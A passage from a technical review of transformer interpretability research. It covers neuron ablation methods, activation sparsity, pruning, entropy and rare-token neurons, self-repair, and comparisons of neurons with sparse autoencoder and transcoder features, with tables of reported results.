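| Peak | 2.93 | 2.35 |
| Mean | 3.09 | 2.43 |
| Zero | 3.19 | 2.49 |
| Resampled, from three kinds of random text | 4.26–4.89 | 4.52–5.88 |

Every method removed the same neurons, and therefore the same information, so the differences come from the replacement values. Resampling probably did so badly because its values came from random or machine-generated text rather than ordinary passages. The ranking doesn't always hold, since values from random tokens gave the lowest loss in RoBERTa when 90% of the neurons were removed. The figures may not apply to feed-forward neurons, which Pochinkov and colleagues avoided because activation functions make their values harder to analyse.

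Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the methods on a common scale. They gave models pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then replacing a with r amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(r − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the distinction between true and false, and −1 replaces the neuron's value with its value on the paired statement. Suppose a neuron is at 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength. Setting it to zero on the false statement is a dose of +2, which doubles the signal without reversing it. Zeroing this neuron therefore signals "false" to the rest of the model for both statements, and someone who thought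 of zero as "off" would misread the result.

### Skipping small activations

Pruning removes a neuron for every input, whereas methods based on activation sparsity keep all the weights and, for each token, skip the neurons whose activations are closest to zero. If a model still performs well with this skipping, that is therefore no evidence that any particular neuron can be pruned.

That tolerance is large. Szatkowski and colleagues define a model's critical sparsity as the highest share of activations it can lose on each token while keeping at least 99% of its original performance. They measured performance as average accuracy on nine benchmarks of reading, reasoning and general knowledge, and used the top-p rule to choose what to keep. Their results for feed-forward neurons were:

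| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.6% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 46.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% | 60.0% |
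| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 65.7% | 68.8% |

Larger models generally tolerate more skipping, though the Qwen models don't follow the trend closely. At its critical sparsity, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B still uses about 6,900 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer on a typical token.

Models tolerated much less skipping when neurons were chosen by gate value alone. Skipping the neurons with the smallest gate values reached the 1% limit at 28% of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and 53% in Gemma 3 27B (both pretrained). A small gate value doesn't reliably show that a neuron contributes little, because multiplying it by a large up value can still produce a substantial activation.

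Critical sparsity also depends on the task. In LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens over many steps, it ranged from 51% on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, to 83% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. An average over nine benchmarks hides this kind of variation and gives almost no weight to anything the benchmarks rarely cover.

Small activations that are negligible individually can add up. Suppose a layer skips 7,000 neurons with activations of about 0.02, and their output vectors have length 1 and point in random directions. Their combined output would have had a length of about 0.02 × √7,000, or 1.7, the same as the output of one such neuron with an activation of 1.7.

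Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, investigated what the skipped activations had supplied. They dropped small values from the inputs to each weight matrix and then added back a vector that is the same for every token. In a feed-forward layer's output matrix, this is equivalent to giving each neuron a small constant activation on top of whatever the skipping rule leaves. They trained only these constants, to bring the sparse model's predictions closer to the full model's. The resulting perplexities on Wikipedia text were:

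| Model | Nothing skipped | 50% skipped | 50% skipped, with constants | 60% skipped | 60% skipped, with constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.75 | 8.34 | 7.83 | 11.62 | 9.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.49 | 6.00 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 6.51 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.99 | 9.75 | 9.26 | 11.38 | 10.42 |

The constants reversed between about a quarter and two-thirds of the increase in perplexity. When only 25% of neurons were skipped, perplexity had risen little, and the constants made it slightly worse in Llama and Mistral.

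Small activations therefore seem to act partly as a steady background that later layers depend on. Zeroing removes that background, whereas mean ablation would have kept it. Much of the remaining loss presumably comes from weak activity that varied with the token, which no constant can replace. This division of the loss is only approximate, because Xu and colleagues also dropped inputs to the attention layers, and constants trained to match predictions can correct other errors too. The result doesn't depend on calibrating and testing with the same text, since constants trained on general web text still brought Llama's perplexity at 50% down to 7.95.

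### Deleting units that look redundant

Claims that most neurons are redundant predate today's large models. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) studied two early transformers, BERT and XLNet. They grouped units whose activations rose and fell together, kept one random unit from each group, and trained simple classifiers on the remaining units. These classifiers did as well as those trained on all the units, even after removing 85% of the units in BERT and 92% in XLNet.

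The units that Dalvi and colleagues removed were entries of each layer's output, not feed-forward neurons. They removed them only from the classifiers' input and never ran the model itself without them. The grouped units could also be far from duplicates. At the setting used for the headline figures, two units could share a group with a correlation of just 0.3, at which one accounts for only 9% of the other's variance. The study therefore shows that the information needed for grammar tagging or sentiment classification is widely available in the model. It does not show that the model could do without most of its units.

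A newer method does delete feed-forward neurons. Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, starts from the idea that a neuron matters if the activation function changes how it relates to its neighbours. The method works as follows:

- record every neuron's values before and after the activation function on a set of inputs
- build one network linking neurons with similar values before the function, and another for the values after it
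- find the patterns in which the two networks differ most, and score each neuron by how strongly its links take part in them
- delete some of the lowest-scoring neurons, recompute the scores and repeat.

Wang applied this to attention units as well as feed-forward neurons, then fine-tuned the smaller model on the test task. Accuracy at judging whether film reviews are positive or negative changed as follows:

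| Units deleted | TinyLlama-1.1B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| 19% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| 42% | 87.8% | 88.8% |
| 61% | 87.7% | 82.3% |

In BERT, deleting 40% of the units slightly raised scores on two of six language tasks and lowered them by 1.5 to 3 points on three others. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, the score fell from 0.56 to 0.40.

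Fine-tuning makes these results hard to interpret as evidence of redundancy, because the remaining neurons may have learned to perform the deleted neurons' functions. In that case, the deleted neurons were replaceable but had been in use. Wang measured damage without fine-tuning only in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and didn't compare the language models with versions that had lost random units. Classifying sentiment into two categories is also a very easy test, which a model could pass even after losing most of its information about chemistry or Portuguese.

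### What average loss hides

Removing the neuron described earlier raises the loss by 5 nats on one token in a million, so the mean loss rises by only 0.000005. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and a rise of 5 nats makes the correct token about 150 times less probable.) Many developers would accept a 3% rise in perplexity from pruning, which is a rise of about 0.03 in mean loss. A model could lose around 6,000 separate features of this kind before exceeding that limit.

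More test text makes the effect easier to detect, but only slowly. If removing the neuron also shifts the loss on other tokens up or down by about 0.01 at random, the rise in the mean reaches twice its standard error only after about 20 million tokens. Looking at the largest increases on single tokens is much more efficient, since a jump of 5 stands out clearly from changes of 0.01. Three million independent tokens give a 95% chance of including at least one such jump. With a hundred passages that contain the feature, the effect would be obvious.

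To reveal rare functions, a test set should over-represent them. It might include less common human and programming languages, specialist subjects and unusual formats, with a separate score for each. It should also include the passages from a very large corpus that most strongly activate each neuron being tested. Researchers should compare the damage from removing these neurons with the damage from removing random neurons on the same passages, and report the effect on the worst-affected tokens as well as the average. Even this test set can't cover a trigger that nobody thought to include, but a neuron's weights can at least show whether any input could activate it.

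### Neurons that act through the final normalisation

Some neurons look inert because researchers measure the wrong effect. A common shortcut is to compare a neuron's output vector with the model's vocabulary and read off which tokens it promotes. By this measure, the neuron mentioned earlier that lowers GPT-2's confidence does almost nothing. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how such entropy neurons operate. (Entropy is a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are.)

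The model's last step multiplies the residual stream by a matrix that gives each token a score, or logit. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix gives almost no weight to about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions, so they barely change the logits directly. But they increase the stream vector's length, so the final normalisation divides everything by a larger number. This shrinks all the logits together, which makes the model less confident without changing the ranking of the tokens.

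Suppose the useful part of the stream has length 10 and the neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 7.5. The total length becomes 12.5, which shrinks the logits to 80% of their size. A gap of 5 between the logits of two competing tokens therefore becomes 4. If the token with the higher logit is correct, the loss rises from 0.007 to 0.018. If the other token is correct, the loss falls from 5.01 to 4.02. The neuron therefore lowers the average loss if the higher-logit token is wrong more than about 1.1% of the time. At exactly that error rate, removing the neuron would change the loss on every token but leave the average unchanged.

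To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their mean values and measured the average absolute change in loss, so that gains and losses could not cancel. They then repeated the ablation with the normalisation factor frozen. Freezing it made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but removed much or most of the ablation's effect for six entropy neurons. One of these six slightly raises the loss when GPT-2 is right and prevents large spikes when it is confidently wrong. On text that repeats itself, capping that neuron at its mean reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%.

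Researchers have found entropy neurons in several model families, including Llama 2 7B. A pruning test that only counts changed predictions would miss them, because removing them seldom changes the top-ranked token. Their unusually long output vectors suggest that they have a function, since weight decay tends to shrink vectors that do nothing.

### Neurons for rare tokens

Researchers have also used mean ablation to look for neurons that matter when the next token is rare. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, ablated each neuron in the last feed-forward layer of Pythia-410M in turn. They averaged the absolute change in loss over English words from the less frequent half of the vocabulary, then ranked the neurons. The ranking had three regimes:

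- a plateau of highly influential neurons, 1.7% of the total
- about 11% whose influence declined with rank along a power law
- the remaining 87.4%, whose influence dropped away much faster.

The plateau was absent early in training and developed gradually. In a follow-up, *Distributed Specialization* (2025), the same three researchers also found it in larger Pythia and GPT-2 models, with about 1% of neurons on the plateau. Common tokens showed a smooth decline with no plateau.

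The researchers conclude that this specialisation for rare tokens is distributed, meaning that the neurons work together without forming a separate unit. Plateau neurons tend to be active together. In Pythia-2.8B, describing their activity took 0.72 dimensions per neuron, compared with 0.89 for random neurons. Rare tokens also don't seem to have their own attention route, since removing any single attention head had little effect on the plateau neurons.

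The evidence against modules is weaker. A standard measure of clustering was higher for plateau neurons than for random ones in all five models, and in the three Pythia models it was about twice as high. The difference was statistically significant in only one of them, but with small groups of neurons, a lack of significance doesn't show that clusters are absent.

It is also doubtful that these neurons store rare content. The model often assigns rare tokens a low probability, and entropy neurons have their largest effects on such tokens. Stolfo and colleagues describe another class, token frequency neurons, which raise or lower every token's logit according to how common it is. Both types are in the last layer and would score highly in this test without storing information about any particular word.

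A neuron dedicated to one rare word, by contrast, would have a low average influence. If it changes the loss by 5 on one in 5,000 of the rare tokens, its average influence is only 0.001. The sample had about 25,000 tokens, so it could easily not include such a word, and the follow-up excluded the rarest tokens because their results were erratic. The 87% of neurons with little measured influence may therefore include some that matter a lot for a single word.

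### Rare features after weight pruning

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) report in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* that rare features survive pruning better than common ones, although rare features might be expected to disappear first because they contribute least to the average. They pruned individual weights, not whole neurons, in three models with 1 or 2 billion parameters, using two methods. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda multiplies each weight by the typical size of its input and removes those with the smallest results. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of the original and pruned models, and counted a feature as surviving if the two dictionaries contained closely matching directions for it.

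| Model and pruning | Perplexity before and after | Rarest fifth of features surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% of weights | 17.7 → 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 17.7 → 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 64.2 → 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 50% | 64.2 → 34,020 | 65.2% | 0.6% |

The survival rate fell steadily from the rarest fifth of features to the most frequent fifth in 11 of 17 combinations of model, method and pruning level, and nearly did so in four more. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many features share, while rare ones depend on more specific weights that pruning is less likely to remove together.

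In the last row of the table, nearly two-thirds of the model's rarest features count as surviving, even though its perplexity of 34,020 means it can barely predict text. Survival in this sense doesn't show that a feature is useful, since its direction can remain in the residual stream after the model has lost the ability to use it.

The matches may also come partly from how the autoencoders were initialized. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random seeds shared only 1 to 4% of their features by the same test. The comparison of original and pruned models uses seed 0 as its reference. If both autoencoders in that comparison started from seed 0, their dictionaries were identical before training. Training adjusts rare features least often, so those features would have moved least and would match whether or not pruning had preserved them. Repeating the comparison with a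 different seed for each autoencoder would test this explanation.

Borobia and colleagues checked whether surviving features matter more to the model's output. Removing well-preserved features changed the output by almost the same amount as removing poorly preserved ones, with differences of at most 1.2%. But each removal also replaced the residual stream with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of it. That replacement probably accounts for most of the measured change, in which case the test is weak evidence about the features' importance.

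Even if rare features survive weight pruning, that does not show that dormant neurons are dispensable. The features in the study are directions in the residual stream, and many neurons may contribute to each. The features are also not extremely rare. In Gemma 3 1B, each autoencoder had 9,216 features with 64 active per token, so the average feature fired on 0.7% of tokens. The evaluation text had only 300,000 tokens, so it would have contained few if any examples of a feature that fires on one token in a million.

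Wanda may prune rare detectors especially heavily. A neuron that reaches 10 on one token in 10,000 has a root-mean-square activation of only 0.1. Wanda scores the neuron's output weights as if its activation were always 0.1, so they are likely to be among the first removed. The study did not check which neurons lost their weights, so it can't show whether the surviving rare features had depended on quiet neurons.

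### When other components compensate

Removing a component can also do less damage than expected because later components respond to the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another often compensated. They also found that late feed-forward layers normally lower the probability of the model's most likely token. Both effects occurred even in models trained without dropout, so adaptation to dropout can't fully explain them. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar self-repair on ordinary text when they removed single attention heads, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

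Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent "repair" after a neuron is removed comes from later neurons that always oppose its signal. Removing the neuron also removes this opposition, and nothing new switches on. Suppose a neuron adds 2.0 to the correct answer's lead, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.8. Removing the first neuron takes away both effects, so the lead falls by only 1.2. An experimenter who expected a drop of 2.0 would conclude that the model had repaired itself.

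To test this, they varied the dose λ applied to one or two important neurons in each of four models, and measured how much each later unit r contributed to the correct true-or-false verdict. If units switched on only when the signal disappeared, the contribution should stay flat and then rise. If they always oppose the signal, it should follow a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The term own_r is the unit's contribution without the earlier signal, and γ_r is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 later units, including feed-forward neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

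This is good evidence for standing opposition in the units tested, at least for doses between −1 and 1. But it comes from a single true-or-false task, and the researchers chose units whose output vectors promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Other kinds of compensation may work differently.

Pruning based on ablating one neuron at a time can mistakenly remove counterweights, which are neurons that offset an earlier signal. Removing a counterweight from the intact model either does nothing or improves the answer, so the neuron looks useless or harmful. It helps only when the earlier signal weakens or reverses, which may never happen in an ordinary test. Developers also can't add up the results of separate ablations, because two neurons that each look expendable may compensate for each other's removal.

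## Learned features compared with the original neurons

If neurons mix features, a different set of units might separate them. Researchers look for these units by training a second model on the network's activations. In early comparisons, the learned features did much better than neurons. In later ones, neurons did much better than they had before, at least when they were strongly active.

### How the dictionaries are trained

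Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder in which each unit works like a ReLU neuron. Given a vector of activations x, it computes

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

x′ = c + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + …

The encoder direction e_i determines when unit i is active, and the decoder direction d_i is what it adds to the reconstruction x′. Training minimises

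L = |x − x′|² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) |d_i|

The first term penalises errors, and the second is an L1 penalty that discourages having many units active. Without the factor |d_i|, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to match. Newer designs enforce sparsity more directly. TopK keeps only the k most active units, and JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero.

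The penalty is the reason to expect units to line up with features. Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B the direction (0, 1). A dictionary with those two directions can rebuild A with one unit at 1, for a penalty of 1. A dictionary tilted by 45 degrees needs two units at 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41. If both features are active, however, the tilted dictionary has the lower penalty, because it needs only one unit at 1.41, while the other dictionary needs two units at 1, for a penalty of 2. The penalty therefore favours the true features only if they seldom occur together.

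A transcoder has the same structure but a different target. It receives the input of a feed-forward layer and tries to produce the layer's output:

L = |FFN(x) − y′|² + sparsity penalty

where y′ is again a weighted sum of decoder directions. Each transcoder unit has input weights, an activation and an output vector, as a neuron does, so researchers can compare the two directly.

### Cleaner units as evidence for superposition

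In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer and found units for things like Arabic script and DNA sequences. It was unclear whether the method would work on large models. Templeton and colleagues applied it to the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million units. Fewer than 300 units were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

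One learned feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When the researchers held it at ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge. Claude 3 Opus wrote better explanations for 100 random learned features than for 100 random neurons. For 82% of the features examined, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

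These results seemed to fit the superposition hypothesis very well. If a layer's neurons are polysemantic and a dictionary recovers far more interpretable directions than the layer has dimensions, the layer was presumably storing more features than dimensions.

The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look, though, because background activity can keep the correlation low even when a neuron responds reliably to a rare feature. For example, if a neuron's activation jumps to 10 whenever a feature appears, on one token in 10,000, and otherwise fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, its correlation with the feature is only 0.2.

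Clean units don't establish superposition either, because an autoencoder that only undid a rotation of the kind Shi and colleagues describe would also have cleaner units than the original layer. The number of units is weak evidence on its own, because the researcher chooses the dictionary's size and one model feature can be split across several units. Large dictionaries also contain dormant units, and in the largest one for Sonnet, 65% of the units never activated on 10 million tokens.

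### Measuring how well units separate concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared the whole distribution of a unit's activations across concepts instead of looking at its top examples. For k concepts, their score is

D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the k distributions are. D is 0 if a unit's activations are distributed identically for every concept and 1 if the distributions never overlap. The averages over all units were:

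| Concepts | Gemma 2 2B | Dictionary of 16,000 units | Dictionary of 65,000 units | DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 8B version) | Its dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Named entities | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

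Learned features scored higher than the original neurons in every comparison, but some of the advantage may come from the score's bias toward units that are rarely active. A unit that is active for only one concept gets the maximum score of 1, so any unit that fires on a single text does too. With four equally common topics, a unit that fires on two random texts scores 1 a quarter of the time. Sparser dictionaries of the same size also scored higher, as would be expected from this bias.

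A second test avoids the problem because it excluded learned features that fired on fewer than 10% of a concept's inputs. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to erase one concept while preserving the others by weakening each activation according to how likely it was to have come from the target concept. This worked better on learned features than on the model's own units in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set whole units to zero instead, learned features had no such advantage and did better in 19 of 40 comparisons.

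Learned features seem to separate these concepts better than the model's own units, but those units were entries of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Ye, Suzuki and Inaba (2025) make a fairer comparison for feed-forward neurons in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They found a similar range of interpretability in neurons and autoencoder features, with autoencoders minimally better on some measures and neurons better on others. The two methods also found different features.

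### Different seeds, different features

If a dictionary recovers the features a model really uses, training it again from another random seed should recover the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the units of two dictionaries to maximize total similarity. They counted a unit as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

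Dictionaries of 32,768 units for a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their units, and dictionaries of 131,000 units for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of one dictionary's units appeared in none of the others. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. It was also higher for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK dictionaries.

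The unshared units included interpretable features. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. Any single dictionary therefore misses features that people would find meaningful. The units that fired least often were the least likely to recur, so a single dictionary is most likely to miss the kind of feature that a dormant neuron might hold.

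Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features account for most of the reconstruction and prediction performance. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. As groups, though, they reflect low-dimensional spaces that recur across seeds. For example, in four dimensions, one dictionary might use the four axes and another the directions (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Every unit in the first then has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every unit in the second, so none counts as shared, yet both sets span the same space.

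### Dictionaries that stay near their random start

Good scores on standard tests don't prove that a dictionary has found the right units. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first trained autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Each feature had a random direction in 100 dimensions, and about 20 were active at a time.

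When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, so recovery was possible. Three other designs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, the rarest features were active on about three inputs in a million and the most common on about 6%. Every design explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%. The recovered features were nearly all common ones.

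An autoencoder can miss most features and still explain most of the variance because some features activate far more often than others. With the range of frequencies in this test, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations. The rarest half account for less than 1%, so representing them would barely reduce the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

On activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, there is no list of true features to check against. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary dictionaries with versions that could barely learn. One version kept random decoder directions throughout training, and another kept random encoder directions. A third let the decoder directions move but kept their similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or more. The constrained dictionaries came close to fully trained ones on every test:

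| Test | Constrained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few units | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version still allows a lot of learning, because a similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given feature would typically have a similarity of about 0.1 with it. Turning that direction 37 degrees towards the feature raises the similarity to about 0.68. The version with fixed decoder directions is a stricter control, but its encoder can still learn when each unit should fire, and interpretability scores depend on when units fire.

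Even so, these results undermine the use of a dictionary as an inventory of a model's features, and the argument that superposition must be present because the dictionary lists more features than the model has neurons. They also make high interpretability scores much less impressive. They don't cast doubt on whether neurons are polysemantic, on features that recur across seeds, or on experiments in which changing a learned feature changes the model's behaviour as its description predicts.

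For dormant neurons, the rare features missing from a dictionary of learned features matter most. If a dormant neuron matches no feature in the dictionary, the neuron may be useless, or the dictionary may lack the rare feature it represents.

### Small circuits of neurons

Researchers can also compare neurons with learned features by counting how many of each a model needs for a particular behaviour. They had generally found that the set needed, called a circuit, was far larger when made up of neurons than of learned features. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by changing the method in two ways.

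Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each sentence had a partner with the opposite number, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and they measured how far the correct verb form was ahead of the wrong one in the model's scores. With m for this lead, averaged over sentences, they judged a circuit C by

faithfulness = [m(only C intact) − m(nothing intact)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing intact)]

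A neuron that isn't intact is held at its average value. If the lead is 4.0 in the whole model, 0.5 with nothing intact and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 94%. Completeness uses the same formula with everything except the circuit intact, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

The first change, using the neurons' activations instead of the entries of the layer's output, accounts for the hundredfold reduction in circuit size mentioned earlier.

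Arora and colleagues also used a better method, RelP, to choose the neurons. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on the partner sentence to its value on the original and averages the gradient of the lead along the way. This takes several passes through the model and can be noisy in deep networks. RelP takes one pass. It treats the network's nonlinearities as fixed for the given sentence, so it can trace credit back through what is effectively a linear model.

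In a gated neuron, for example, RelP treats the sigmoid factor of SiLU as a constant and splits the credit between the two inputs. If the gate input is 2 and the up input is 3, the activation is about 5.3. Multiplying each input by its gradient would credit each with the full 5.3, which counts the activation twice. RelP halves the gradients, so each input gets about 2.6 and the two credits add up to the activation.

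With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's 458,752 feed-forward neurons, and roughly as many units as a circuit of learned features needs. Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons that handle the step from a city to its state when the model has to name the state's capital, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

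This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every concept is spread thinly across a whole layer. The 200 neurons may still be polysemantic, since each might have other functions in other sentences. The remaining neurons were held at their averages, so they still supplied any constant input that later layers rely on. The model could do without their variation from sentence to sentence, but this was tested only for one very common grammatical rule in sentences built from simple templates.

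### Transcoder features that match neurons

If neurons were poor units, a transcoder's learned features should rarely reproduce them. Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski tested this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, using 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

A gated neuron has two sets of input weights and a transcoder unit has only one, so they first had to find a single input direction for each neuron. Write g for gate_i · x and u for up_i · x. When g is well above zero, SiLU(g) is close to g, the activation is close to gu, and the input direction that raises it fastest is about

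u gate_i + g up_i

In strong activations, g and u tend to be similar in size, so the direction is roughly up_i + gate_i if u is positive and up_i − gate_i if u is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treated every neuron as two units, one for each sign. A learned feature matches a neuron if its encoder is close to one of these directions and its decoder is close to the neuron's output vector with the corresponding sign. The minimum similarity was 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Random directions in a space of this size rarely have a similarity above 0.1.

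Matching features formed a distinct cluster in most of the transcoders. They were a minority of the dictionary but much more active than the rest:

| Model | Matching share of dictionary, two-thirds of the way through | Share of activations there | Share of activations, first half of layers | Share of activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
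| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% | 42% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 24% | 34% |

(The first two columns of figures use a threshold of 0.6 and the last two use 0.7.)

Matches are usually more common in later layers, though not in the smallest Qwen model. They also become more common as the Gemma models get larger, partly because the number of neurons grows while every dictionary has 262,000 units. In one layer of the 27B model, about 97,000 features match a neuron, but the layer has only 43,008 combinations of neuron and sign, so many neurons must each match several features.

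The features that matched neurons were also the most reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders from different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. With 32,000 units, 9,800 features recurred in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of those matched neurons. With a million units, 22,000 recurred and 10,500 of those matched neurons, so a transcoder about thirty times as large had little more than twice as many stable features. Many of the features that didn't match neurons had hardly moved from their random starting directions, which fits what Korznikov and colleagues found.

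This pattern depends on the type of transcoder. A JumpReLU version with 262,000 units had about 67,000 features that recurred across seeds, and only 13,000 of them could be neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain the rest, so neurons may not be the only stable structure in the layer.

They also compared each transcoder's local derivative, or Jacobian, with the layer's. The Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in the output for any small change in the input. In the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the layer's. The features that matched neurons did just as well alone, while the other features alone reached only about 0.05. Much of what the transcoder had learned about how the layer responds to its input therefore came from copies of neurons.

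Even 0.3 is low, and weakly active neurons may be part of the reason. A neuron with g = 0 and u = 2 has zero activation, but if g rises to 0.1, the activation rises to about 0.1. At g = 0, the neuron therefore contributes to the derivative but not to the output. A transcoder with a few dozen active units can't reproduce thousands of these small sensitivities, and Shabalin and Piotrowski calculate that no approximation with so few components would come very close.

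A match between a transcoder feature and a neuron doesn't show that the neuron has a single meaning. The layer's output is a sum over its neurons, so a transcoder can imitate the layer well by copying a strongly active neuron, whether that neuron responds to one thing or several. The matches are evidence against the layer's features being completely rotated relative to its neurons, but only if we assume that transcoders find features and not just convenient pieces of the calculation.

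An arithmetic example gives some causal evidence. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and setting them to zero cut accuracy from about 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream, and removing them all cut accuracy to 31%. Removing only the 63 that closely match neurons cut it to 75%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of training. But accuracy fell from 75% to 31% when these 24 were removed along with the 63, so they may be partial copies whose contribution shows only when the main signal is already weak.

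### Concepts that need several neurons

Single neurons fail badly on word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and looked in the first six layers for the unit that best detected each one. They then checked whether the passage that activated this unit most strongly contained the pair:

| Model | Best neuron | Best transcoder feature |
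|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.6% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 20.1% | Not tested |

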